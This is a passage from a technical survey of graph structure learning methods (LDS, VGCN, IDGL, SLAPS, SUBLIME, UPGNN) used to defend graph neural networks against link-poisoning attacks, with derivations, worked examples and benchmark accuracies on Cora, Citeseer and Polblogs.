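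To classify a node, LDS draws 16 graphs from the final probabilities and averages the GCN's predictions. Running the GCN once with $P$ as its matrix of link weights would give a different answer, because the GCN is not linear. It could also take longer, because the drawn graphs are sparse. With all of Cora's citations as input, they average about 6,276 links, less than 0.2 per cent of all possible pairs.

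### LDS when links are missing

Franceschi and colleagues tested robustness in 2019 by deleting links at random and training on what was left. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Share of links kept | GCN, Cora | LDS, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | LDS, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.1 | 74.2 | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| 50% | 73.6 | 79.0 | 66.8 | 73.3 |
| 75% | 77.7 | 81.5 | 69.3 | 74.6 |
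| 100% | 79.8 | 84.1 | 70.7 | 75.0 |

LDS improved accuracy most when the most links were missing. It also added about 850 links to the full Cora graph and improved accuracy by more than four points, so the original citations were not the best graph for the task. Adding random links during GCN training changed accuracy by only about half a point in either direction, so extra links alone do not explain the improvement. For three example nodes on Cora, LDS gave links within a class 10 to 100 times the average probability of links between classes.

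We can learn little about attacks from these results, because the test contained no false links and the deletions were not chosen to do damage. Metattack and Nettack mostly insert links, and LDS starts by giving each inserted link a probability of 1. After that, its objective does not refer to the input graph. The probability of a false link falls only if lowering it reduces the error on the held-out labels, and most links have little effect on the few nodes with labels.

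Another experiment in the same study is more useful for defence. Franceschi and colleagues discarded the citations and linked each paper to the 10 or 20 papers with the most similar features, so an attacker who can change only links cannot influence the graph. With this starting graph, LDS reached 71.5 per cent accuracy on both Cora and Citeseer. Logistic regression on the same features reached 60.8 and 62.2, and a GCN that used the nearest-neighbour graph unchanged reached 66.5 and 68.3. On Citeseer, LDS without citations was slightly more accurate than the GCN with all of them. The held-out labels probably account for part of that lead, but the plain nearest-neighbour GCN also beat logistic regression by about six points on each dataset. A defence that uses the input graph should therefore beat a method that builds its graph from features, as well as a classifier that uses no graph.

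### A prior built from the input graph

Elinas, Bonilla and Tiao (2019), in *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph*, also give every link its own probability, but they keep the input graph in the objective. Their Bayesian method, VGCN, starts with a prior probability for each link and then uses the labels to update it to a posterior.

Under the prior, a link in the input graph is real with probability $\rho_1$, and a pair that is unlinked in the input graph has a real link with probability $\rho_0$. Elinas and colleagues chose $\rho_1$ from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99 by accuracy on validation labels, and fixed $\rho_0$ at 0.00001. With $\rho_1$ at 0.25, the prior implies that about three out of four links in the input graph are false. The value of $\rho_0$ implies that about 37 of Cora's 3.7 million pairs are missing a real link.

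The exact posterior would again require a sum over every possible graph. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, here a separate probability $q_{ij}$ for each pair, and adjusts these probabilities and the classifier weights to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{S\sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(Y_L\mid X,S)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is high when the GCN predicts the known labels well on graphs drawn from $q$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$. The expression is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the known labels. It has the same form as the general objective for graph structure learning, with the divergence as the penalty.

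For a single link, the divergence is

$$q\log\frac{q}{\rho}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is that link's prior probability. Lowering an input link from a prior of 0.5 to 0.1 costs 0.37. Raising an absent link from 0.00001 to 0.5 costs 5.06, almost 14 times as much. This prior therefore makes it much easier to remove links than to add them, which suits a defence against inserted links but makes it hard to restore deleted ones.

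In practice the prior often had less influence than the formula suggests. Elinas and colleagues found that the penalty could outweigh the labels and keep $q$ from changing, so they multiplied it by a factor of at most 1. They chose the factor by validation accuracy, which led to the full penalty in 32 per cent of their attack experiments and a factor between 0.01 and 0.0001 in the rest. With a factor below 1, the method no longer estimates the posterior of the stated model. The penalty still had an effect, partly because it is summed over millions of pairs.

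VGCN also needs a gradient through the random draw, and it gets one by softening the draw. It picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$S_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\log\frac{q_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. If $q_{ij}$ is 0.25 and $\tau$ is 0.5, then $u=0.9$ produces a link of weight 0.9 and $u=0.5$ produces one of weight 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the same draws give weights within 0.0001 of 1 and 0. The result changes smoothly with $q_{ij}$, so ordinary gradients work. Every pair now has some weight, however, and each pass through the GCN has to process all of them. Elinas and colleagues also tried drawing strict 0-or-1 links with another gradient estimator. The softened version was more accurate on Cora and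 Citeseer at every level of attack.

### VGCN under a poisoning attack

These experiments used an existing attack by Bojchevski and Günnemann, which poisons a graph without using labels. Unlike Metattack, it is not designed to increase the classifier's errors, and it was not adapted to VGCN. Elinas and colleagues used it to remove 500, 1,000 or 2,000 links, or to add 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000, with ten attacked graphs for each setting. Adding 5,000 links roughly doubles the number of links in Cora and Citeseer.

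All the methods held up fairly well when the attack only removed links. When it added links, every method lost accuracy, but VGCN lost the least, and its lead was clearest at 5,000 added links. VGCN also beat RGCN, a GCN variant designed to resist attacks. Elinas and colleagues show the accuracies only as box plots, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the lead. When they repeated the tests with random choices of labelled nodes, all accuracies dropped slightly, and VGCN still led when many links were added. None of the seven competing methods was a feature-only baseline.

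On Polblogs, which has no node features, 5,000 added links are only about 30 per cent of the original number. The Bayesian methods were the most robust there, though the differences were small. LDS was the least accurate method in every setting. Elinas and colleagues suggest that without features, the labels and the graph may hold too little information to fit so many parameters. VGCN has as many link probabilities as LDS, so the number of parameters cannot fully explain the result. One difference is that VGCN has a prior, which keeps a link probability near its prior value when the labels provide no information about it.

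Elinas and colleagues also looked at the learned links in several parts of an attacked Citeseer graph and found that few of the added links ended up with a probability of 0.5 or more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a representative run on Citeseer the highest prior probability was 0.25, so all links, false or true, started below 0.5. A better test would compare how far false and true links moved from their starting values.

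### IDGL: links from similar representations

LDS and VGCN need a separate parameter for every pair of nodes. Elinas and colleagues tried a more compact version of VGCN in which each node has two vectors of 100 numbers, and the inner product of two nodes' vectors sets the probability of a link. This cut the number of parameters on Cora and Citeseer from about 4.5 million to 600,000. The results varied more between runs and were considerably worse in most cases.

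Chen, Wu and Zaki (2020), in *Iterative Deep Graph Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, take the idea further. Their method, IDGL, learns a similarity function that applies to all pairs. For nodes with vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ it computes

$$s_{ij}=\cos(w\odot v_i,\ w\odot v_j)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The trainable vector $w$ determines how much each feature counts. IDGL uses several such vectors, four on Cora, and averages the resulting similarities. It then sets every value below a threshold to zero.

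At first, the vectors $v_i$ are the raw features. After one GCN layer, each node has a learned representation, and IDGL computes the similarities again from these representations. A better graph should yield better representations, which should yield a better graph. IDGL repeats this until the learned graph hardly changes, or for at most ten rounds. Training then adjusts the GCN and the similarity function together, using the classification loss and the penalties on the learned graph from all the rounds.

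IDGL never relies on the learned graph alone. In round $t$, the GCN uses the mixture

$$\mu L+(1-\mu)\big[\eta\,\bar S^{(t)}+(1-\eta)\,\bar S^{(1)}\big]$$

$L$ is the input graph, scaled by node degrees. $\bar S^{(1)}$ is the graph built from raw features, and $\bar S^{(t)}$ is the latest graph built from learned representations. Both are scaled so that each row sums to 1. The mixing weight $\mu$ sets how much the input graph counts, and $\eta$ divides the remaining weight between $\bar S^{(t)}$ and $\bar S^{(1)}$.

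### Three nodes and a mixing weight

Suppose node 1 has the features (1, 1), node 2 has (1, 0) and node 3 has (0, 1). Nodes 1 and 2 belong to one class and node 3 to another. An attacker has deleted the true link 1–2 and inserted a false link 1–3, so the input graph contains only the false link.

With ordinary cosine similarity, node 1 has a similarity of 0.71 to both node 2 and node 3. If training gives the second feature less weight, setting $w$ to (1, 0.5), the similarity of nodes 1 and 2 rises to 0.89 and that of nodes 1 and 3 drops to 0.45. A threshold of 0.7 then restores the deleted link between nodes 1 and 2 and excludes the false one between nodes 1 and 3.

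Each node's similarity to itself is 1, so after scaling, node 1's weights are 0.53 for itself and 0.47 for node 2. Mixing restores the false link to node 3. With $\mu=0.2$, the weights for nodes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20. With $\mu=0.8$, they are 0.11, 0.09 and 0.80, so node 1's new representation consists mostly of node 3's features.

This also affects the next round. To keep the arithmetic short, let the GCN layer do nothing except average over neighbours, and leave $w$ as it is. The similarities are then:

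| Round | 1–2 (true) | 1–3 (false) | 2–3 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from raw features | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Second, $\mu=0.2$ | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Second, $\mu=0.8$ | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

At $\mu=0.2$, only the true link passes the threshold of 0.7, though the false link 1–3 now comes close. At $\mu=0.8$, both false links pass and the true one fails. Averaging makes linked nodes more alike, so a false link in the mixture raises its own score in the next round. Training could counteract this by changing $w$ and the GCN weights, if doing so helps fit the labels. The second weight also helps, because a fraction $1-\eta$ of the learned part always comes from raw features, which an attacker who can change only links cannot alter.

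### How much IDGL relies on the input graph

On clean Cora, Chen and colleagues got their best accuracy, 84.5 per cent, with a mixing weight of 0.8. Accuracy fell to 82.4 per cent at 0.6 and 80.9 per cent at 0.5. With the weight at 0.8 and $\eta$ at 0.1, the input graph supplied 80 per cent of the mixture, similarities of raw features 18 per cent, and the repeatedly updated graph only 2 per cent. Cora's features are never negative, so neither is the weighted cosine between two papers. With a threshold of zero, the raw-feature graph therefore linked every pair of papers with a word in common.

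The updated graph affected accuracy despite its small share of the mixture, which was 20 per cent on Citeseer. When Chen and colleagues stopped after one round, accuracy fell from 84.5 to 83.5 per cent on Cora and from 74.1 to 71.0 per cent on Citeseer. Removing the penalties on the learned graph lowered accuracy to 84.3 per cent on Cora and 71.5 per cent on Citeseer.

Weighting the input graph at 80 per cent suits a clean graph. IDGL cannot reduce this weighting if the graph is attacked, because $\mu$ is fixed during training, so every false link keeps at least $\mu$ times its scaled weight in the input graph. A defender who suspects an attack has to choose a lower $\mu$ in advance or select one by validation accuracy.

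The robustness test in the 2020 study depends on this choice. Chen and colleagues randomly removed links from Cora, or added them between unlinked pairs, with a probability of 25, 50 or 75 per cent. IDGL matched or beat the GCN and LDS when links were missing. When links were added, the other two methods failed completely and IDGL still performed reasonably well, according to a chart that does not list the accuracies. If every unlinked pair had a 25 per cent chance of gaining a link, as the description of the test implies, Cora would have gained more than 900,000 false links alongside its 5,429 true ones. Almost all the links would then be false, and a defender would do best to ignore the graph.

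Chen and colleagues attribute the result to a lower mixing weight, tuned on validation labels. The test therefore shows that IDGL can fall back on a graph built from features when the input graph is plainly useless. An attack that changes 5 per cent of the links is a harder case, because the input graph is still mostly right and validation accuracy may favour a high mixing weight. The comparison also lacked a feature-only baseline.

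### Parameters, new nodes and the attacker's reach

IDGL learns the graph with far fewer parameters than the other methods. Chen and colleagues count 28,836 trainable parameters on Cora. The GCN has 23,040 of them, and the other 5,796 belong to the similarity function, which consists of four vectors with an entry for each of the 1,433 words and four with an entry for each of the 16 learned dimensions. They describe LDS as similar in size, with 23,040 parameters, but this is exactly the size of the GCN, so it leaves out the millions of link probabilities that LDS learns.

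| | Free matrix (Pro-GNN) | Link probabilities (LDS, VGCN) | Similarity function (IDGL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph parameters on Cora | about 3.7 million | about 3.7 million | 5,796 |
| Adding missing links | through the nuclear norm or the classifier loss | in LDS, if held-out labels favour it; in VGCN, against a strong prior | wherever two nodes are similar enough |
| Nodes that arrive after training | retrain | retrain | apply the same function |
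| Role of the input graph | starting point and closeness penalty | starting point; in VGCN, also the prior | fixed share of the mixture |

A method that learns a separate number for every pair of nodes can treat two links differently even if the nodes they join have identical features. IDGL cannot do this in its learned graph, though the links can still differ in the mixture, which includes the input graph. In exchange, a few labels can influence every link in the learned graph, since all the links depend on the same $w$. A change to $w$ that raises the similarity of two labelled papers also raises it for other pairs that share the same words.

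The shared function also handles new nodes, which a fraud detector needs if it receives new accounts every day. Franceschi and colleagues note that LDS would need retraining from scratch if nodes were added later, because it has no probabilities for their links. Chen and colleagues tested IDGL on documents it had not seen in training, treating each document as a graph of its words. The test involved no attack, and IDGL classified 83.6 per cent of a collection of newsgroup posts correctly, against 81.3 per cent for a GCN on a nearest-neighbour graph.

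The similarity function makes features a more attractive target for an attacker. Chen and colleagues assume that only the links are noisy. If an attacker can edit one account's features, IDGL may link that account to many accounts of another class without any change to the input graph. An attacker who can only change links can still add false ones between nodes with similar features, which IDGL would strengthen instead of removing. LDS and VGCN are less exposed because they compare features only through the classifier, but they have to learn from the labels alone that a link between dissimilar nodes is suspicious.

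VGCN's prior also ignores a link's position in the graph, so it assigns the same probability to a link inside a dense community and a stray link between two communities. Pro-GNN's nuclear norm can distinguish them. In *From topology learning to graph generation*, a review of methods for learning graphs, Dong, Wai and colleagues (2026) call the assumption of independent links restrictive because real graphs contain clusters and other repeated patterns. They mention an alternative, which is to estimate a model of communities from the noisy graph, draw new graphs from that model and average the predictions. Elinas and colleagues had included such an ensemble in their comparison. With randomly chosen labelled nodes, it was slightly better than VGCN when the attack removed 1,000 or 2,000 links, and worse when the attack added many.

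Two-level optimisation has outlasted the methods of 2019 and 2020. Dong and colleagues use it as the general form for learning a graph to serve a prediction task, with validation loss at the upper level and training loss at the lower. They interpret Pro-GNN as a version that replaces the nesting with penalties, and they point to newer algorithms that can handle non-convex losses. They are interested in graphs that improve predictions, whether or not anyone has tampered with the input. Bahi gives Pro-GNN as the example of a defence against tampering that learns a clean graph.

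## Why labels alone teach the graph too little

LDS, VGCN and Pro-GNN have to learn millions of numbers, but Cora has only 140 labels to learn them from. Each label provides information only about nearby links, so the labels provide no information about large parts of the graph.

### The reach of a label

Because a GCN with two layers reaches two links out from each node, the loss at a labelled node $u$ depends on a link only if at least one of its ends is $u$ or a neighbour of $u$. Every other link has a gradient of zero, so its weight stays at its starting value unless a penalty moves it. The same applies to absent links. If an attacker deletes a link between two nodes that are both at least two steps from any label, the classifier loss can't restore it. (There is a small exception, because a GCN scales each link by the degrees of its ends. A link one step further out changes one of those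 degrees and so has a slight effect on the loss.)

Roughly 65 per cent of the links in Cora get no signal from the labels. A paper in Cora has four links on average, so each end of a link has about three other neighbours, and the link gets no signal if none of these eight nodes has a label. Each node is unlabelled with probability $1-140/2708=0.948$. If labels fall independently, all eight are unlabelled with probability $0.948^8\approx0.65$.

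Fatemi, El Asri and Kazemi (2021), in *SLAPS*, call this problem supervision starvation. For a graph with $n$ nodes, $q$ random labels and $m$ links placed at random, they derive the probability that a link gets no signal:

$$\Big(1-\frac{q}{n}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{q}{n-1}\Big)\prod_{i=1}^{2q}\left(1-\frac{m-1}{\binom{n}{2}-i}\right)$$

The first two factors give the probability that neither end has a label. The product covers the $2q$ ways of pairing one end with one labelled node, and gives the probability that none of these pairs is linked. With Cora's numbers the result is 59.4 per cent. It is lower than the rough estimate because well-connected nodes are more likely to sit at the end of a link, and in a random graph of this size each end has about four further neighbours instead of three. Fatemi and colleagues also counted the starved links in the real graphs:

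| Dataset | Nodes | Labels | Starved links, random graph | Starved links, real graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 140 | 59.4% | 48.8% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 120 | 75.7% | 65.2% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 60 | 96.7% | 91.6% |

The problem is smaller when there are more labels. The Pro-GNN experiments used 10 per cent of the nodes for training, which gives a rough estimate of $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent.

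In *Towards Unsupervised Deep Graph Structure Learning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) looked for the effect in a graph that Pro-GNN had learned. They picked 40 Cora papers from two classes, half of them labelled, and found more links among the labelled papers than among the unlabelled ones. The sample is small, but starvation should produce this pattern.

A deeper network would extend each label's reach, but it also averages more times, which makes nodes harder to tell apart. Fatemi and colleagues trained a graph and a GCN on Cora with the classification loss alone. Accuracy was 66.2 per cent with two layers, 67.1 with four and 55.8 with six.

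### Two-level optimisation has the same gap

LDS might seem to escape this problem, because a link also affects its held-out loss indirectly, through the classifier's weights. Ghanem, Vaiter and Keriven (2023), in *Gradient Scarcity with Bilevel Optimization for Graph Learning*, prove that this indirect route doesn't reach the starved links either. Their proof covers a network with $k$ layers that adds up neighbours' features without degree scaling, and it has three steps:

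1. With fixed weights, the prediction at a node doesn't depend on a link whose ends are both at least $k$ steps away.
2. The classifier's weights start at random values that have nothing to do with the graph. Each training step then changes them using only the predictions at the training nodes. If a link is at least $k$ steps from every training node, no step depends on it, so the final weights don't either.
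3. A link that is at least $k$ steps from every training node and every held-out node therefore has no effect on the held-out loss, and its gradient is exactly zero.

The held-out labels still help because they add to the number of labels. LDS uses 390 labels on Cora in total for the classifier and the graph, which lowers the rough estimate of starved links from 65 to 29 per cent.

Ghanem and colleagues also studied a classifier with unlimited reach, which ignores features and spreads the known labels over the graph by penalising different predictions for linked nodes. With this classifier, a link's gradient is no longer zero, but it has an upper limit proportional to $(1-\mu)^{a+b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the link's distances from the nearest training and held-out labels, and $\mu$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the graph and the choice of training nodes. This limit shrinks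 exponentially with distance. It was loose in their experiments, but the gradients also shrank exponentially.

They then tried three remedies. One penalises nodes with few links. Another replaces the separate link weights with a small neural network that computes each weight from the differences between two nodes' features, much as IDGL computes links from a shared similarity function. The results on Cora, with a GNN as the classifier, were:

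| Graph | Accuracy on held-out labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input graph, unchanged | 77.4% | 77.0% |
| Two-level optimisation | 94.9% | 76.2% |
| With the penalty on low degrees | 94.1% | 80.3% |
| With the shared function | 97.4% | 82.0% |

Two-level optimisation alone fitted the held-out labels well but gave slightly lower test accuracy than no graph learning. Ghanem and colleagues started each link at a random weight between 0 and 1, and links that received no training signal from the labels kept those random weights. LDS starts existing links at a probability of 1, so this problem should affect it less.

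The third remedy makes distant links trainable by joining nodes up to six steps apart. It needed too much memory to run on Cora. On a synthetic graph of 256 nodes, it trained the most links of the three remedies but lowered test accuracy, probably because the same labels now had to determine many more weights. Getting a gradient to every link is therefore not enough to learn a better graph.

The penalty on low degrees gives every link a gradient, but that gradient depends only on the degrees of the link's two ends and contains no information about whether the link is false. The shared function is more useful for a defence, because what it learns from links near labels carries over to links elsewhere. It can still overfit, as Ghanem and colleagues found when they made its layers large. They did not test any of the remedies under attack.

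### SLAPS: predicting hidden features

Few of Cora's papers have labels, but all of them have features, and SLAPS uses these as additional training targets. Fatemi and colleagues assume that a graph which is good for predicting features is also good for predicting classes. Their method trains two GCNs on the same learned graph $S$. One classifies nodes, and the other fills in features that the method has hidden. The total loss is

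$$\mathcal L_{task}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{features},\qquad \mathcal L_{features}=\ell\big(X_M,\;g_\phi(\tilde X,S)_M\big)$$

$\tilde X$ is the feature table with some entries hidden, $g_\phi$ is the second GCN, and $M$ marks the entries used to score it. For yes-or-no features, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network assigns a high probability to the correct value.

Each training step on Cora goes as follows:

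1. Compute $S$. In the main versions, a small neural network transforms the features, and each node is linked to the 15 or 20 nodes with the most similar results. Another version makes every entry of $S$ a free parameter.
2. Change a random 10 per cent of the ones in the feature table to zeros.
3. Let the second GCN predict the hidden ones and a sample of real zeros. Without the real zeros, it could get a perfect score by predicting 1 everywhere.
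4. Let the first GCN predict classes from the intact features.
5. Adjust both networks and the parameters of $S$ on the total loss, with $\lambda$ set to 10.

Suppose the method hides a word that a paper contains. Suppose also that the paper has two true neighbours that contain the word and a false one that doesn't, and that the second GCN averages over the paper and its neighbours. The average is $2/4=0.5$, so the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.5=0.69$. If the false link's weight drops to 0.2, the average rises to $2/3.2=0.63$ and the loss falls to 0.47. Reducing the loss therefore lowers the false link's weight, even if no nearby paper has a label.

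Fatemi and colleagues checked whether the method helps where supervision starvation should be worst. On Cora, predicting hidden features improved accuracy by 38.0 per cent for test nodes without a labelled neighbour in the learned graph, and by 8.9 per cent for the others. When the number of labels per class was cut from 20 to five, the improvement rose from 10.0 to 16.7 per cent on Cora and from 7.0 to 22.0 per cent on Citeseer.

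They also tried a simpler alternative, which penalises the distance between the learned graph and a fixed graph of similar nodes. It worked well, but not as well as predicting features. A fixed graph counts redundant features several times, and it pulls the learned graph towards one set of links when many others might work just as well.

For robustness, Fatemi and colleagues replaced a share of the links in the input graph with random ones and used the result as the starting point for $S$. The table shows what happened on Cora:

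| Links replaced | Version | False links removed | Lost links restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Classification loss only | 62.8% | 51.4% |
| 25% | With hidden features | 76.2% | 58.3% |
| 50% | Classification loss only | 54.9% | 35.8% |
| 50% | With hidden features | 70.4% | 44.5% |

Predicting features improved both kinds of repair. However, the counts do not include how many true links SLAPS removed along with the false ones, and replacing links at random is a much weaker test than Metattack.

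SLAPS needs features that an attacker hasn't touched. For graphs without features, such as Polblogs, Fatemi and colleagues suggest computing substitutes from the links. In an attacked graph, those substitutes would reflect the attacker's changes.

### SUBLIME: agreement with a slowly changing graph

SUBLIME, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses no labels at all to learn the graph. It compares the learned graph with a second graph, which they call the anchor. At the start the anchor is the input graph, and the learned graph links nodes with similar features. Each training step on the learned graph then works like this:

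1. Make an altered copy of both graphs by removing random links and setting random feature columns to zero.
2. Run the same two-layer GCN on both copies, followed by a small neural network. This gives each node $i$ one vector $z_i$ from the learned graph and another, $z'_i$, from the anchor.
3. Adjust the learned graph and the networks so that the two vectors of the same node become similar and those of different nodes become dissimilar.
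4. At regular intervals, move the anchor slightly towards the learned graph.

The loss for the third step is the average over all nodes, and over both directions of comparison, of

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(z_i,z'_i)/t}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(z_i,z'_k)/t}}$$

where the temperature $t$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is close to 1 when node $i$'s learned vector matches its own anchor vector much better than any other node's. Every node contributes a term, so links far from labels also receive a gradient.

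The fourth step replaces the anchor $B$ with $\tau B+(1-\tau)S$. If the anchor never changed, the learned graph would tend to copy the anchor's errors. But updating the anchor too fast adds poor links from early in training to it. On Cora, accuracy was 82.1 per cent with a fixed anchor ($\tau=1$), 84.2 with $\tau=0.9999$ and 70.9 with $\tau=0.99$.

This setting matters for defence because the input graph may contain false links. After 1,000 updates with $\tau=0.9999$, the input graph still makes up 90 per cent of the anchor, so an inserted link keeps at least 90 per cent of its original weight there. With $\tau=0.99$, almost none of the input graph remains, but that was the worst setting on Cora. A slow update keeps useful information from the input graph, but if that graph has been attacked, it also trains the learned graph to match the attacker's changes. Randomly removing links does reduce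 the influence of any single false link.

On clean graphs SUBLIME was more accurate than the GCN, scoring 84.2 per cent against 81.5 on Cora, 73.5 against 70.3 on Citeseer and 81.0 against 79.0 on Pubmed. Liu and colleagues tested robustness on Cora by randomly adding or removing links, at rates of up to 90 per cent. According to their charts, SUBLIME matched or beat both the GCN and Pro-GNN throughout, and its lead was largest when most links had been removed. They call this a test against adversarial graphs, but no attacker chose the changes, and the method did best against deletions, which do less damage than additions.

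### STABLE: cleaning links with label-free representations

STABLE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, filters links as GCN-Jaccard does, but measures similarity with learned representations. According to *Rethinking Structure Learning For Graph Neural Networks* (2024), it first makes altered versions of the graph by using links between nodes with similar features and changing links to simulate attacks. It then compares nodes by similarity and applies a top-$k$ filter to keep helpful links and remove adversarial ones. Learned representations can match two papers on the same subject even if they share no words, whereas GCN-Jaccard would treat a link between them as suspicious.

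Filtering always involves a trade-off between removing false links and keeping true ones. Suppose a graph has 100 true links and an attacker adds 10 false ones. A filter that removes 30 per cent of all links, or 33, removes at least 23 true ones, even if it catches every false link. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (2024) measured this effect in STABLE. As the filter became stricter, the links it kept were mostly clean, but it also removed many clean ones, and losing this information considerably limited STABLE's robustness. The paper proposes a rival method, whose own filter had the same problem. After filtering, that method adds new links between nodes with similar features, the same likely class and nearby positions in the graph.

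### UPGNN: Pro-GNN without the classifier

Shen, Shi and colleagues (2024) present UPGNN in *Unsupervised Deep Graph Structure and Embedding Learning*. The method keeps almost all of Pro-GNN, including the penalties on the learned graph, but replaces the classifier loss with one that needs no labels.

The new loss trains a GNN to compute a vector $h_i$ for each node that contains as much information as possible about the node's surroundings in the learned graph. Training maximises the sum, over each node $i$ and its neighbours $j$, of

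$$w_{ij}\,I(h_i;x_j)+I(w_{ij};S_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}=\sigma(h_i^\top h_j)$$

The first term measures how much $h_i$ reveals about the neighbour's features $x_j$. The second measures how well the similarity of the two vectors, $w_{ij}$, matches the weight of the link. $I$ stands for mutual information, which is hard to compute exactly, so Shen and colleagues estimate it for the features with

$$-\log\big(1+e^{-D(h_i,x_j)}\big)-\mathbb E_{x'}\log\big(1+e^{D(h_i,x')}\big)$$

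$D$ is a trainable function that scores pairs of vectors, and $x'$ holds the features of a randomly chosen node. The estimate is high if $D$ gives high scores to real neighbours and low scores to random nodes.

The rounds are the same as in Pro-GNN, except that the gradient steps taken while $S$ is fixed update the GNN and $D$ instead of a classifier. Labels are used only after this training, to fit a logistic regression that classifies the nodes from their vectors $h_i$.

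The method still depends on the penalties to weaken false links, because as long as a false neighbour remains in $S$, the label-free loss also trains $h_i$ to contain information about that neighbour's features. When Shen and colleagues tested the terms separately on Cora, the low-rank term performed best, as it did for Pro-GNN.

They tested UPGNN against Metattack, with these accuracies in per cent:

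| Dataset | Perturbation rate | GCN | SLAPS, two-stage | UPGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 83.5 | 75.5 | 83.6 |
| Cora | 5% | 76.6 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Cora | 15% | 65.1 | 68.3 | 74.2 |
| Cora | 25% | 47.5 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| Citeseer | 0% | 72.0 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| Citeseer | 25% | 56.9 | 66.6 | 68.3 |
| Polblogs | 0% | 95.7 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| Polblogs | 25% | 49.2 | 50.8 | 68.2 |

UPGNN had the highest accuracy in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and perturbation rate, and it lost little or no accuracy on clean graphs. The attack was again non-adaptive.

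The SLAPS column refers to a version that learns the graph only from hidden features and trains the classifier afterwards. Oddly, it did better on Cora at a 5 per cent perturbation rate than on the clean graph. Its results fell steadily at higher rates, so this version must have used the attacked links. In the main SLAPS experiments the method ignored the citations, so attacking them would have made no difference.

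Shen and colleagues did not compare UPGNN with Pro-GNN, the method most similar to it. Their GCN figures match those in the Pro-GNN experiments, which used the same split proportions, so a rough comparison is possible. On Cora, UPGNN was 4.2 points less accurate than Pro-GNN at a perturbation rate of 5 per cent, 2.8 points less accurate at 10 per cent, and 1.7 points more accurate at 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, it was slightly less accurate on Citeseer and five points more accurate on Polblogs.

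### What separate training gives up

In the Pro-GNN tests, two-stage training was almost ten points less accurate than joint training on clean Cora. UPGNN doesn't use the classifier loss either, yet it matches joint Pro-GNN on the clean graph. The two-stage version therefore lacked a signal to stop the penalties from discarding useful links, but this signal doesn't have to come from labels.

Labels still seem to help under light attacks, where Pro-GNN performs better than UPGNN, but on Cora Pro-GNN's advantage is gone at a perturbation rate of 25 per cent.

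A cleaner comparison comes from experiments that ignore the citations and build a graph from features alone. Liu and colleagues collected these accuracies, in per cent, for the standard number of labels:

| Method | Labels used to learn the graph | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | no graph | 60.8 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| GCN on a nearest-neighbour graph | no | 66.5 | 68.3 | 70.4 |
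| SLAPS, two-stage | no | 72.1 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| SUBLIME | no | 73.0 | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| SLAPS, joint | yes | 73.4 | 72.6 | 74.4 |

Adding the classification loss to SLAPS improved accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points. SUBLIME, which learns the graph without labels, came within a point of this joint version of SLAPS on all three datasets. The choice of label-free signal therefore mattered about as much as the labels did.

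The benefit of joint training also depends on how the method represents the graph. Fatemi and colleagues found the two-stage version competitive with the joint one when the graph was a free matrix. Labels add little to such a matrix because it can't apply what it learns near the labelled nodes to the rest of the graph. Combining labels with a shared function, which can generalise in this way, worked better. Ghanem and colleagues also expect the best results from combining labels with unsupervised learning, since a purely unsupervised method ignores the information in labels.

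None of the methods in the table uses the citations, so no attack on the links could lower these figures. At a 25 per cent perturbation rate on Cora, UPGNN scored 71.4 per cent and Pro-GNN 69.7. Both had more training labels than SUBLIME and SLAPS. The splits differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but under such a heavy attack a defender may do better by discarding the input graph and learning a new one from the features. This offers less to gain on Pubmed, where joint SLAPS is only two points better than logistic regression.

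Methods that learn the graph without labels can still rely on labels for validation. Fatemi and colleagues used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training the two-stage version of SLAPS. A defender with no labels to spare for validation would have to choose the stopping point and the penalty weights another way.

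## The cost of scoring every pair of nodes

The largest graph in the attack tests so far is Pubmed, with 19,717 nodes, but a fraud detector may have to handle millions of accounts. Most structure learners can't handle graphs near that size, because a learned graph can have an entry for every pair of nodes, while an ordinary GNN stores only the links that exist.

### Memory and time on paper

A learned graph on $n$ nodes has $n^2$ entries, and each takes 4 bytes in the usual number format. If the entries are trainable, as in Pro-GNN, training also needs a gradient for each one, and Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages per entry. That makes four copies:

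| Graph | Nodes | One copy | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, largest connected part | 2,485 | 25 MB | 99 MB |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB | 6.2 GB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 459 GB |

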